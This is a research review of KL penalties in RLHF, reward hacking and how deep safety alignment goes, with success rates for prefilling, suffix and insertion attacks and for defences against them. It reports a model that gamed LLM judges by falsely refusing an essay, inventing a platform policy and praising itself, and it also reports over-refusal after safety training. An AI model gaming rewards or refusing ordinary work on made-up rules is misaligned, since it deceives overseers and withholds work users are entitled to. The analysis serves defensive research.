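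These results show that the peak rises slowly with more data, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest reward models, a curve in ln M without the square root fitted about as well as one with it, and slightly better when 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The square-root curve fitted the larger reward models better.

The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not whether it occurs at a KL divergence of ln(pM), which would be hard to check because p is a theoretical quantity. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested only reweighting sampled responses by the exponential of their reward, which approximates the exact solution of the penalized objective. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

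### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges to score answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied how reliable such judges remain when another model is trained on their scores. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three language models on the smaller judges' scores, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

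With judges that scored directly, most of the language models eventually reached the maximum score of 9, while gpt-oss-120b rated their answers lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Liu and colleagues then repeated the training of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against their largest direct judge, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight. They report that runs with weights above 0.01 could still get high scores from the training judge.

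High training scores under the strongest penalties suggest that the model still had a lot of freedom. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers to a standard deviation of one. If the rescaled scores were a fixed reward, the exact solution at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of one answer over another that scored one standard deviation lower by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty of ordinary size does not compensate for a weak judge. It does not show whether a much larger penalty would prevent the hacking, or how much useful learning that penalty would also prevent.

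When the judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose along with the training score, which seemed to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found a Llama model had learned to fool both judges. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused and claimed platform policy forbade writing essays. It then invented the text of that policy and added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. It also fooled GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

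These runs had no KL penalty, and the study tested different penalty weights only with a judge that scored directly, so it does not show whether a penalty would have prevented the false refusals. The result does affect how far the other synthetic experiments can be trusted. A fall in the gold reward is still strong evidence of hacking, since the model is doing worse by a standard it did not train on. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, because the gold judge is also a model and can make the same mistakes as the judge it was used to train. Safety training could have a similar problem, because an invented policy and a confident refusal can look like good behaviour.

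### Recipes that leave out the penalty

Like Mistral, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, to let the model move further from its starting point, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The Kimi team kept the penalty to stabilize training.

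A rule-based reward, such as one that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, makes the same comparison however far the language model has moved from its starting point. But a learned reward model's scores become less reliable as the language model's text moves away from the reward model's training data.

Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty for three kinds of reward. The first was a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the results against reference answers. The other two scored answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format, and the other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. All the trained models came from the Qwen 2.5 family. The table shows the percentage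 of comparisons won for the first reward and the percentage of correct answers for the other two.

| Reward | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
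| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The penalty helped in every comparison with a learned judge and in none with the rule. The largest difference was for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a language-model judge. Without a penalty, that model ended with 1.9% of its answers correct, far below where it had started. Ackermann and colleagues saw the smaller model, trained against the same judge, add excessive brackets and new HTML tags that earned high scores.

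This result does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compared runs at the same KL divergence, while Ackermann and colleagues compared the best result from each training method. A penalty that only stops a run sooner would not change the first comparison but could greatly improve the result in the second. Early stopping may not explain the whole improvement, because the reward-model runs without a penalty also stopped early, based on their win rate in training, and still did worse. However, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for each model size, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well.

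The contrast with Liu and colleagues' results is harder to explain. Ackermann and colleagues' judge was given the correct answer to each problem, while Liu and colleagues' judges rated open-ended writing without an answer key. A penalty may be enough to keep a model away from odd formatting when solving the problem properly already earns a good score. The penalty would have less effect if the judge's ordinary preferences were wrong, because the model could then exploit them in fluent text.

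Rule-based rewards can be hacked too. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model without a penalty on a harder mathematics benchmark and grouped the questions by the initial accuracy in their category. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, but it fell in every other group, including from 76.2% to 73.9% in the next-easiest. All five groups still ended above their initial accuracy, so dropping the penalty did much less harm than it did with the language-model judge. Ackermann and colleagues propose a different safeguard, gradient regularization, which outperformed the KL penalty in these comparisons.

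### Variety

Under the exact solution, a smaller β magnifies the effect of reward differences, which also narrows a model's outputs. Suppose two jokes are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model happens to score one 0.1 points higher. The trained model produces the favoured joke 1.1 times as often at β = 1, but about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01.

The same effect applies across the whole range of answers. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the KL divergence of the optimal model is 1/(2β²). At β = 1 that is 0.5 nats, the same as keeping only 61% of the reference model's answers (by probability). At β = 0.5 it is 2 nats, the same as keeping 14%, and at β = 0.25 it is 8 nats, the same as keeping one answer in 3,000. Training is meant to cause some of this narrowing, because the dropped answers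 score worst. It becomes mode collapse when the model also loses good answers that the reward model happened to score slightly lower.

Experiments broadly agree with this prediction. *SuperHF* (2023) describes a training method that uses a reward model with a supervised loss. It compares two training runs of a LLaMA model that differed only in the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of zero, the model reached the highest rewards but gave very similar answers to every prompt. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the answers were almost as varied as the original model's. Starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and varied answers.

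*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same trade-off over a much smaller change in β. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made outputs more varied and lowered the reward model's score. Raising the sampling temperature during training, which makes token choice more random, had a smaller effect on variety. The paper credits earlier work by Kirk and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues with showing that KL divergence strongly affects the balance between variety and alignment. However, it measures alignment by the reward model's score, which is a proxy, so the experiment can't show whether the score fell because the outputs got worse or because the model exploited the reward model less.

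A KL penalty can preserve variety that the reference model already has, but it can't reward a model for finding anything new. That matters in red-teaming, where one model learns to write prompts that provoke harmful answers from another, and testers want the widest possible range of prompts. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no value of β produced prompts that were both effective and varied. Directly rewarding prompts that differed from earlier ones worked better. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also added its own novelty reward, which increased variety at the same β without lowering the reward score.

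The KL penalty is therefore one way to protect variety, and developers who loosen it could make up for some of the lost protection by rewarding variety. None of these experiments measured variety and deep safety together, so any figure for how much variety a safety-trained model would lose is an assumption.

### Capability

*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) measured how β, the KL coefficient, affects general language ability. It trained language models to make predictions that better match how long people take to read each word, using coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500. It also tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Higher coefficients led to smaller increases in perplexity and smaller KL divergence, but also to smaller gains on the reading-time task. Even with a coefficient of 500, the models consistently improved on that task over the starting model.

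A coefficient of 500 would be very large in most RLHF, but the reward in this experiment was a mean squared error with a large magnitude. The optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so multiplying both by 100 leaves it unchanged. We can therefore tell little about how tight a penalty is from β unless we also know the scale of the reward.

*UpSkill* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for giving distinguishable kinds of answer to the same problem. Its KL coefficient was set to 1 to make the penalty about as large as that reward. With no reward for correct answers, a Qwen model trained this way solved 55.0% of problems on a single attempt, close to the original model's 53.4%. The share it solved at least once in several attempts rose from 86.0% to 90.0%. The penalty also stabilized training for another model, R1, whose performance often collapsed without it.

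Safety training tests the trade-off more directly. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that aligned models are more confident when they refuse harmful requests than when they comply. They measured confidence by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy was 0.477 for safe answers to attacks and 1.161 for harmful ones. They then used GRPO to reward low entropy, with 15,000 prompts and no safety labels.

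This reward is a proxy, since a model can be confident and wrong, or can confidently refuse harmless questions. The table shows the results at different values of β. The defence rate is the percentage of attacks the model resisted, averaged over 20 attack methods. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval is a programming test. The results at β = 0.001 match the paper's main results for Llama-3.1-8B, so the first row gives that model's scores before training.

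| β | Defence rate (%) | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 84.3 | 70.9 | 59.1 |
| 0.01 | 93.6 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 98.3 | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.001 | 99.1 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7 | down 5.6 points | down 3.7 points |

At β = 0.01 the penalty limited safety, and 6.4% of attacks still succeeded. Halving β, which loosens the penalty, cut that to 1.7% and gave the best general scores in the sweep. Lowering β by another factor of 50 cut successful attacks to 0.3% but lowered both general test scores by several points. Shen and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the model had overfitted to patterns of refusal.

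The trade-off therefore appeared at the loose end of the range but not at the tight end. One would expect this if a small movement from the reference model produces most of the safety gain and further movement mainly makes the model more extreme. The results come from a single kind of reward, and the differences between the two middle rows are too small to matter much.

A KL weight of 0.01 was too strong in this experiment, while a weight ten times larger failed to stop reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment, although both used GRPO with rescaled rewards. The experiments used different rewards and different amounts of training data (15,000 prompts in one and about 117,000 in the other). The model may also have to diverge more to raise its reward in one experiment than in the other. Lowering entropy requires changing the probabilities of many tokens, so the KL divergence can add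 up quickly over a long answer.

Longer training had an effect similar to a smaller β. Shen and colleagues found that mathematical performance improved at first, but as safety approached its maximum, the model became more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions. They recommend stopping at an intermediate point or choosing a suitable KL penalty. This fits Gao and colleagues' comparison of the penalty to early stopping.

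The defence rate measures how often a model resists attacks, and a model could raise it by refusing more firmly from the first token. A higher rate at a smaller β is therefore evidence that loosening the penalty can strengthen safety, but it does not show that the model recovers better after a harmful prefix.

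## Does deep safety require moving far from the base model?

Another part of the argument for a trade-off is that the KL penalty keeps safety shallow. If so, loosening the penalty alone should make a model better at recovering from a harmful opening. Two mathematical accounts from 2026 instead attribute shallow safety to a training signal that is weak or absent at later positions.

### Where the training signal comes from

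Young starts with a function that scores the harm in a complete response from 0 to 1. After the first t tokens, the expected harm h_t is the average score over all the ways the model might finish the response. Each new token can raise or lower h_t, but these changes average out to zero because h_t already averages over every possible next token.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and opens with a compliant phrase the other 10%. A refusal stays harmless. After a compliant opening, the model switches to a refusal at the twentieth token 20% of the time and otherwise completes the harmful answer. Expected harm is 8% before the first token. It becomes 0% if the model opens with a refusal and 80% if it opens with compliance. After a compliant opening, it changes only at the twentieth token, to 0% if the model switches to a refusal and 100% if it continues.

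Young calls the average squared change in expected harm at a position its harm information. In the example, it is 0.058 at the first token, 0.016 at the twentieth and zero everywhere else. The values always add up to the variance of the harm score, which here is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074.

Training follows the gradient of average harm with respect to the model's weights θ. Young shows that this gradient splits into one term per position:

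$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\right] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The last factor is the score function, the direction in which to change the weights to make token y_t more likely. The covariance is large when the choice of token strongly affects expected harm, and training then makes the less harmful tokens more likely. If expected harm is the same for every possible token, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient.

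For the proof, Young writes the harm score as its starting average plus the change at each position. Changes before position t are already fixed when the model draws token t, so they cannot vary with it. Changes after position t average out to zero whichever token the model draws. Only the change at position t remains.

The harm horizon is the position after which a response's harmfulness is settled. The gradient is zero at every later position. If the model in the example never abandoned a compliant answer once it had started one, the horizon would be the first token, and training to reduce harm would not change how the model continues such an answer. When harm is only mostly settled, the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information at that position.

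Young then finds where the KL penalty and the harm term balance. If harm has only a small weight in the objective, the KL divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to that position's harm information. This would explain why Qi and colleagues found most of the divergence in the first few tokens.

*ShallowDefend* offers some support for Young's result, using a model that assesses a request before committing to an answer. The KL divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions builds up during the assessment, peaks near the token that marks the decision, and then fades. When the decision moves, the divergence moves with it, as Young's result predicts. Both versions also stay far from the base model throughout the response, because the base model starts answering immediately. Much of that distance comes from the format of the answer, so a high KL divergence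 from the base model at late positions is not in itself evidence of deep safety.

### What a smaller β would change

Young's objective gives harm a weight λ and the KL term a weight of one. This is the usual objective divided by β, so λ equals 1/β. For small λ, the divergence at a position grows with λ², so halving β roughly quadruples it wherever tokens still affect harm. Beyond the harm horizon, tokens no longer affect harm, so the divergence is zero and lowering β does not increase it. The penalty holds those later positions near the reference model, but removing it would not push them towards recovery.

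This conclusion depends on harm being decided early, and data on prefilling attacks suggest it often isn't. Even after forty supplied tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful response only 57% of the time. If that figure is representative, the model's next words after a harmful opening still strongly affect whether the response is harmful. The gradient at those positions is small mainly because the model almost never reaches them. In the earlier example, if training cuts compliant openings from one in ten to one in 10,000, the harm information at the twentieth token falls from 0.016 to 0.000016, and the gradient there also shrinks a thousandfold.

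The exact solution of the penalized objective gives a further check, which Young does not carry out. Suppose the reward is minus the harm score, and a response that recovers from a harmful opening counts as harmless. The optimal model's log-odds of recovery are then 1/β higher than the reference model's (the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p))). If the reference model recovers 1% of the time, the optimal model at β = 0.1 recovers 99.6% of the time. A fairly strong penalty would therefore allow deep safety, if training found the optimum.

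Training gives the model little incentive to learn to recover from a harmful opening. If the model opens harmfully once in 10,000 responses, learning to recover at β = 0.1 would improve the objective by only about 0.00005, on a scale where complying with every request lowers it by 1. The samples also contain very few examples to learn from. A run of 100,000 responses would include about ten harmful openings, and at a 1% recovery rate, it would have only about a one in ten chance of including even one recovery. A smaller β makes recovery more attractive in theory but does not make it appear in the samples, and it probably makes harmful openings rarer still.

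One experiment suggests that changes like those a smaller β would produce can sometimes help. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model at each step of an answer, and lowered the probabilities of tokens that the base model favoured more strongly than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap. The success rate of an attack that supplied four harmful tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method exaggerates some of the differences between the two models. Lowering β has a similar effect on the exact solution, since halving β doubles every difference in log-probability from the reference model.

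The aligned model must therefore have leaned at least slightly towards safe continuations after those four tokens, or exaggerating its differences would not have helped. But Bach and colleagues changed the model's outputs directly at every position, so the model did not need to reach a harmful opening during training. Their result shows that an existing tendency can be amplified, but not that training with a smaller β would amplify it.

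### How early harm is settled

Studies of harmful-content detectors give evidence about where the harm horizon lies. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring responses as a model writes them, reports that only 1.25% of the samples examined had their first harmful word among the first ten, so most harmful answers begin with harmless text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that a detector trained on partial responses caught about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

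*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested several classifiers on responses cut off at different points. Given the first 30% of a response, they ranked harmful cases above harmless ones about 85–95% as accurately as they did with the full text.

In a 400-token response, 30% is 120 tokens, so these results don't support a horizon of five or ten tokens. They fit a gradual decline in harm information better than a sharp cut-off. However, a detector identifies harm that is already visible, whereas Young's horizon depends on whether the model could still change course. A compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" contains nothing harmful, but it may still determine the outcome if the model almost always continues by complying. A detector can also flag a harmful answer that the model could have stopped at the next sentence.

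The harm function can also shorten the horizon. Young treats it as fixed and known, but in practice it is a reward model trained on limited data. If that model scores a response mainly on its opening, a later change of course earns no credit, so there is no training signal there, even if the change would have prevented real harm. A reward model that credits late recovery would restore some signal, but only in responses where the model being trained reached that point.

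### The tendency to continue what has begun

Young's theorem covers training on a model's own responses, but much safety training uses refusals written in advance. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain that this training can also be shallow because of autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. Qi and colleagues found that a base model that has written "I cannot fulfill" will usually finish the refusal without any safety training.

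Supervised training raises the probability of each token in the sample refusal. The gradient on that token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) is one minus the token's current probability. If the base model gives a later token a probability of 0.98, the gradient is only 0.02. Training therefore mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, which the base model gave low probability, and barely changes those of later tokens.

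Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for DPO. They assume that after some position, the base model gives each next token in the training response a probability above 1 − ε for some small ε. Each later token's contribution to the gradient is then at most a constant times √(2ε)/(1 − ε). The proof also assumes that the model's outputs change smoothly with its weights, that gradients stay bounded, and that the total update is small. A long or aggressive training run could break the last assumption, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about later positions.

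Lyu and colleagues assume much more about probabilities than their measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in a refusal or a harmful answer rose sharply after the first few positions, but it levelled off at around 0.5. They regard this as evidence for a softer form of consistency, since ordinary text usually has many acceptable next words. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on a token's logit is still half as large as it would be for a completely unexpected token, so the measurements suggest that training weakens at later positions but doesn't stop.

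This account doesn't depend on a KL penalty. The loss for supervised fine-tuning contains no reference model. In DPO, the reference model only affects how strongly the loss weighs each pair of answers, and the gradient still comes from the same token probabilities. If the account is correct, supervised fine-tuning without a penalty should still produce shallow safety, which is easy to test.

Lyu and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 harmful requests. They trained one version on ordinary refusals and another on the same refusals placed after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, so that it learned to recover. Neither loss had a KL term, and both gave equal weight to a set of harmless instructions with the original model's answers. The table shows how often each model produced no recognizable refusal phrase in its next 50 tokens after an attacker supplied the start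 of a harmful answer.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Trained on ordinary refusals (%) | Trained on recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 9.0 |
| 75 | 81.6 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 84.3 | 20.9 |

Training without a penalty did not make the first model's safety any deeper. The training data made the difference, though even the model trained on recovery became less reliable as the supplied text grew beyond the 50 tokens it had trained on. The test is limited because the starting model had already gone through RLHF, the harmless instructions kept it near its original behaviour on ordinary requests, and counting refusal phrases can misjudge an answer. But the gap is far too large for these limits to explain, and it is the most direct evidence against the claim that the KL penalty causes shallow safety.

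Consistency also means that a harmful continuation can start partway through a response. In another attack, Lyu and colleagues inserted 50 harmful tokens at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time against the model trained on ordinary refusals and 22.3% of the time against the one trained on recovery. When they trained a third model to recover from insertions at many positions, the rate fell to 3.4%. Measuring depth only from the start of a response therefore misses attacks that begin later.

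Bach and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence all later predictions and depend on less context. They treat tokens to which the base model still gives a higher probability than the aligned model does as signs of incomplete training. Among the first few tokens of a response, they counted about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. But whenever two distributions differ, each gives some tokens a higher probability than the other does, and the tokens they found were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The count alone is therefore weak evidence about safety, and their argument about gradients is less precise than the other two.

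### The price of recovery

If ordinary training gives almost no signal for recovery, one remedy is to add it directly. Young proposes an objective that penalizes a model for failing to recover:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\right] + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\left(1-\pi(R|x,y_{<t})\right)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

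Training minimizes the sum. Q is a distribution of harmful prefixes that the developers choose, and R is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that suggest a return to safety. The coefficient μ sets the strength of the recovery penalty, and γ, which is at most one, reduces it at later positions. Because Q supplies the prefixes, training can reach later positions without the model producing the prefixes itself.

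Writing b for the penalty's weight at a given position, μγ^(t−1), the optimum beyond the harm horizon has a simple form. The model keeps the base model's distribution but multiplies the odds of a recovery token by e^b, so the log-odds rise by exactly b. If p₀ is the base model's probability of recovery and p is the new one, the KL divergence at that position is

$$b\,p - \ln\left(1-p_0+p_0 e^b\right)$$

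For example, raising the probability of recovery tokens from 1% to 90% moves their log-odds from −4.60 to 2.20, which requires b = 6.79. The KL divergence is 6.79 × 0.9 − 2.29, or about 3.82 nats. This is the smallest divergence that achieves the increase, because the optimum changes only the total probability of recovery tokens relative to all other tokens.

With γ = 1, the same penalty applies at every position, and recovery stays at 90% or above as long as the base model's own recovery rate is at least 1%. With γ = 0.99, the penalty weakens with distance, and recovery would fall to 50% after about 39 supplied tokens and to 11% after 99. Doubling μ would delay the fall to 50% by only about 69 tokens. An attacker who can supply a long enough prefix can therefore defeat any version with γ below one.

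The guarantee covers only the kinds of prefix that Q contains, which may explain why training on harmful openings transferred poorly to Lyu and colleagues' insertion attack. It also covers only one token, and a model that writes "I" after a harmful prefix might continue with "I cannot help with this" or "I recommend starting with". A 90% chance of a recovery token therefore means a 90% chance of a safe answer only if the model's tendency to continue what it has begun leads it to complete the refusal.

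### Which responses the KL term counts

Young infers a trade-off from this objective. If every position needs extra divergence, the total grows with the length of the response, so Young concludes that uniform depth (γ = 1) "requires unbounded total KL divergence from the base model." Whether this is a problem for the usual penalty depends on how the total weights each prefix.

Young's objective uses the ordinary KL term. Young states in an appendix that this term averages over the trained model's own responses, while the recovery term draws its prefixes from Q.

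But the proof in the same appendix that bounds the total KL from recovery averages the KL divergence over Q. Under Q, a harmful prefix of 100 tokens counts in full, even if the model would never write it. At 3.82 nats per position, recovery at 100 positions adds up to 382 nats, and the total grows without limit as responses get longer. This total is harmful-prefix KL, whereas the usual penalty measures own-output KL.

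Young does not compare the two, but the formula above makes it simple to do so. Suppose the trained model reaches a harmful prefix once in 10,000 responses. The 3.82 nats needed there add only about 0.0004 nats to own-output KL. Recovery at later positions adds almost nothing, because the model usually doesn't get that far. If it recovers nine times in ten at each position, only one harmful opening in ten continues to the next position, and one in a hundred to the one after. The total is 3.82 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …), or 4.24 nats for each harmful opening, however long the response is. Averaged over all responses, that is still about 0.0004 nats.

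Refusing in the first place requires far more KL than recovery does. Cutting the base Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 1% requires at least 1.09 nats of own-output KL, nearly 2,600 times as much as uniform recovery. If the reference model is fine-tuned and already gives harmful answers only 5% of the time, reaching 1% takes about 0.025 nats, still about 60 times as much as uniform recovery.

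The result depends on how often the model starts a response harmfully and how often the base model recovers when that happens. The table shows the KL divergence from the base model needed to raise recovery to 90% after a single harmful prefix, for different base-model recovery rates. It again assumes that the model reaches the prefix once in 10,000 responses.

| Base model's recovery rate | Rise in log-odds (b) | KL after the prefix (nats) | Added to own-output KL (nats) |
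|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.8 | 3.8 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01% | 11.4 | 8.0 | 0.0008 |
| 0.0001% | 16.0 | 12.1 | 0.0012 |

Even if the model began one in a hundred responses harmfully, uniform recovery from a 1% base rate would add only about 0.04 nats. The usual penalty would make up a large share of the total penalty only if the model often started harmful answers, and then its ordinary refusals would already be failing.

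Young's remark on the mismatch between the two averages supports the same conclusion. The KL term counts a prefix only as often as the model produces it, so the effective strength of the recovery penalty is the weight b multiplied by the ratio of the prefix's probability under Q to its probability under the model. If a prefix makes up 1% of Q and 0.01% of the model's responses, the ratio is 100, and a weight of 0.068 has the effect of 6.8. A KL penalty on the model's own outputs therefore hardly resists recovery training.

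This removes the reason to loosen the penalty. A developer could keep β unchanged, retain most of its protection against reward overoptimization, and still train the model to recover from harmful prefixes. However, the analysis assumes that the model can change its behaviour after those prefixes without changing it elsewhere, and real models use the same weights for both.

### Own outputs, harmful prefixes and benign prompts

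How far deep safety requires moving from the base model depends on whether the distance is measured on the model's own outputs, after harmful prefixes, or on benign prompts.

Measured on its own outputs, a deeply safe model can be almost as close to the base model as a shallowly safe one. Most of its divergence comes from refusing, which the shallowly safe model also does. The two safe models differ in continuations that neither often produces.

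After harmful prefixes, a deeply safe model has to be far from the base model, unless the base model already recovers well. No choice of β or training method can avoid this, because any change in the probability of recovery creates KL divergence. In Bach and colleagues' measurements, the aligned Llama model's divergence from its base model on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 nats at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. After they suppressed the tokens favoured by the base model, the divergence fell from about 10 nats at early positions to about 6 at late ones.

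Those values are larger than recovery alone requires. Raising recovery from 1% to 99.8% at one position takes about 4.6 nats, and a model that has recovered doesn't need to do so again at every later token. The suppressed tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, so much of the extra divergence probably had little to do with safety. If the base model recovers poorly, deep safety requires a large harmful-prefix KL, but a large KL isn't a good target in itself.

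In principle, deep safety requires no divergence from the base model on benign prompts. Closeness on these prompts matters most for capability, since a model's skill at mathematics or translation doesn't depend on what it would write halfway through a harmful answer. Young's concern about lost fluency and knowledge rests on the total divergence, which includes harmful prefixes and so is weak evidence about fluency elsewhere. Any loss there would have to come from changes to weights that the model also uses on benign prompts.

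Because the model uses the same weights at every position, training on the opening also shifts later tokens. Young shows that beyond the harm horizon these shifts are uncorrelated with harm, and predicts that an aligned model can differ from its base model at late positions without recovering more often.

The same mechanism could spread the effects of recovery training to ordinary answers. Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-million chance at each token of breaking off an ordinary answer to apologize, and training after harmful prefixes raises that to one in a thousand. About 39% of 500-token answers would then stop with a needless apology. The own-output KL on those prompts would be about 2.3 nats, thousands of times the KL from recovery. If the training prompts include ordinary requests, a KL penalty would strongly discourage this side effect of deeper safety while barely affecting recovery.

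Training on one kind of prompt harms performance on another when their gradients conflict. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the immediate loss of reasoning ability from a safety update is proportional to how far the safety gradient points against the reasoning gradient. If the two gradients are at right angles or point in broadly the same direction, a small update does not reduce reasoning ability. Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient and also train on reasoning problems. Their models have high KL divergence on safety data and low divergence on general data, which shows that developers can get one without the other by using these measures, but not that this happens without them.

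Their guarantee applies only to small steps and protects only the abilities represented in the reasoning data. Young also questions whether a transformer of limited size can learn to recover from every kind of harmful prefix. If it can't, recovery training may produce a cruder rule, such as apologizing whenever a dangerous topic appears, which would also change the model's answers to harmless questions about that topic.

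## Training for deeper safety and what it costs

Several groups have trained or steered models towards deeper safety. Their results give some idea of how much this changed the models' ordinary answers and what the models lost.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, which is to train the model to recover after it has started a harmful answer. Each of their 256 safety examples combines a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They place the first k tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, and the model learns to produce the refusal from there. In half the cases k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. When k is above zero, the text typically begins as a set of instructions, breaks off and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request".

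Meta has not published the full safety-training pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the finished chat model. They minimized

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(r|x,h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y'|x')\right]$$

with α = 0.2. In the first term, x is a harmful request, h the harmful answer and r the refusal. In the second, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original chat model's own answer to it. Recoveries therefore carry a tenth of the total weight, ordinary refusals another tenth, and copied answers the remaining four fifths.

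The objective has no KL term, but the copied answers do the same job. If π₀ is the original model and the copied answers are samples from it, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[-\log \pi(y|x)\right] = H(\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(π₀) is the entropy of the original model's answers, which training cannot change, so fitting the copies means minimizing a KL divergence from the original model. Unlike the usual penalty, this anchor averages over the original model's answers instead of the trained model's, and it covers only harmless instructions. It would still discourage needless apologies. In the earlier example, where 39% of 500-token answers broke off to apologize, the usual KL divergence was about 2.3 nats. In this direction it is about 0.5 nats, which is still a large loss. No similar anchor keeps the model close to the original after harmful prefixes.

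The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized suffix (AdvBench requests) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
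| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The gains against supplied openings are very large, but all of these openings fall well within the 100 tokens covered in training. A similar model from Lyu and colleagues became less reliable when the supplied text went beyond its training range. Optimized suffixes still worked nearly one time in five, perhaps because the suffix stays in the prompt and keeps influencing the model after the opening. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model's safety, though often less completely than it broke the original model's, and fine-tuning on harmless data also did less damage.

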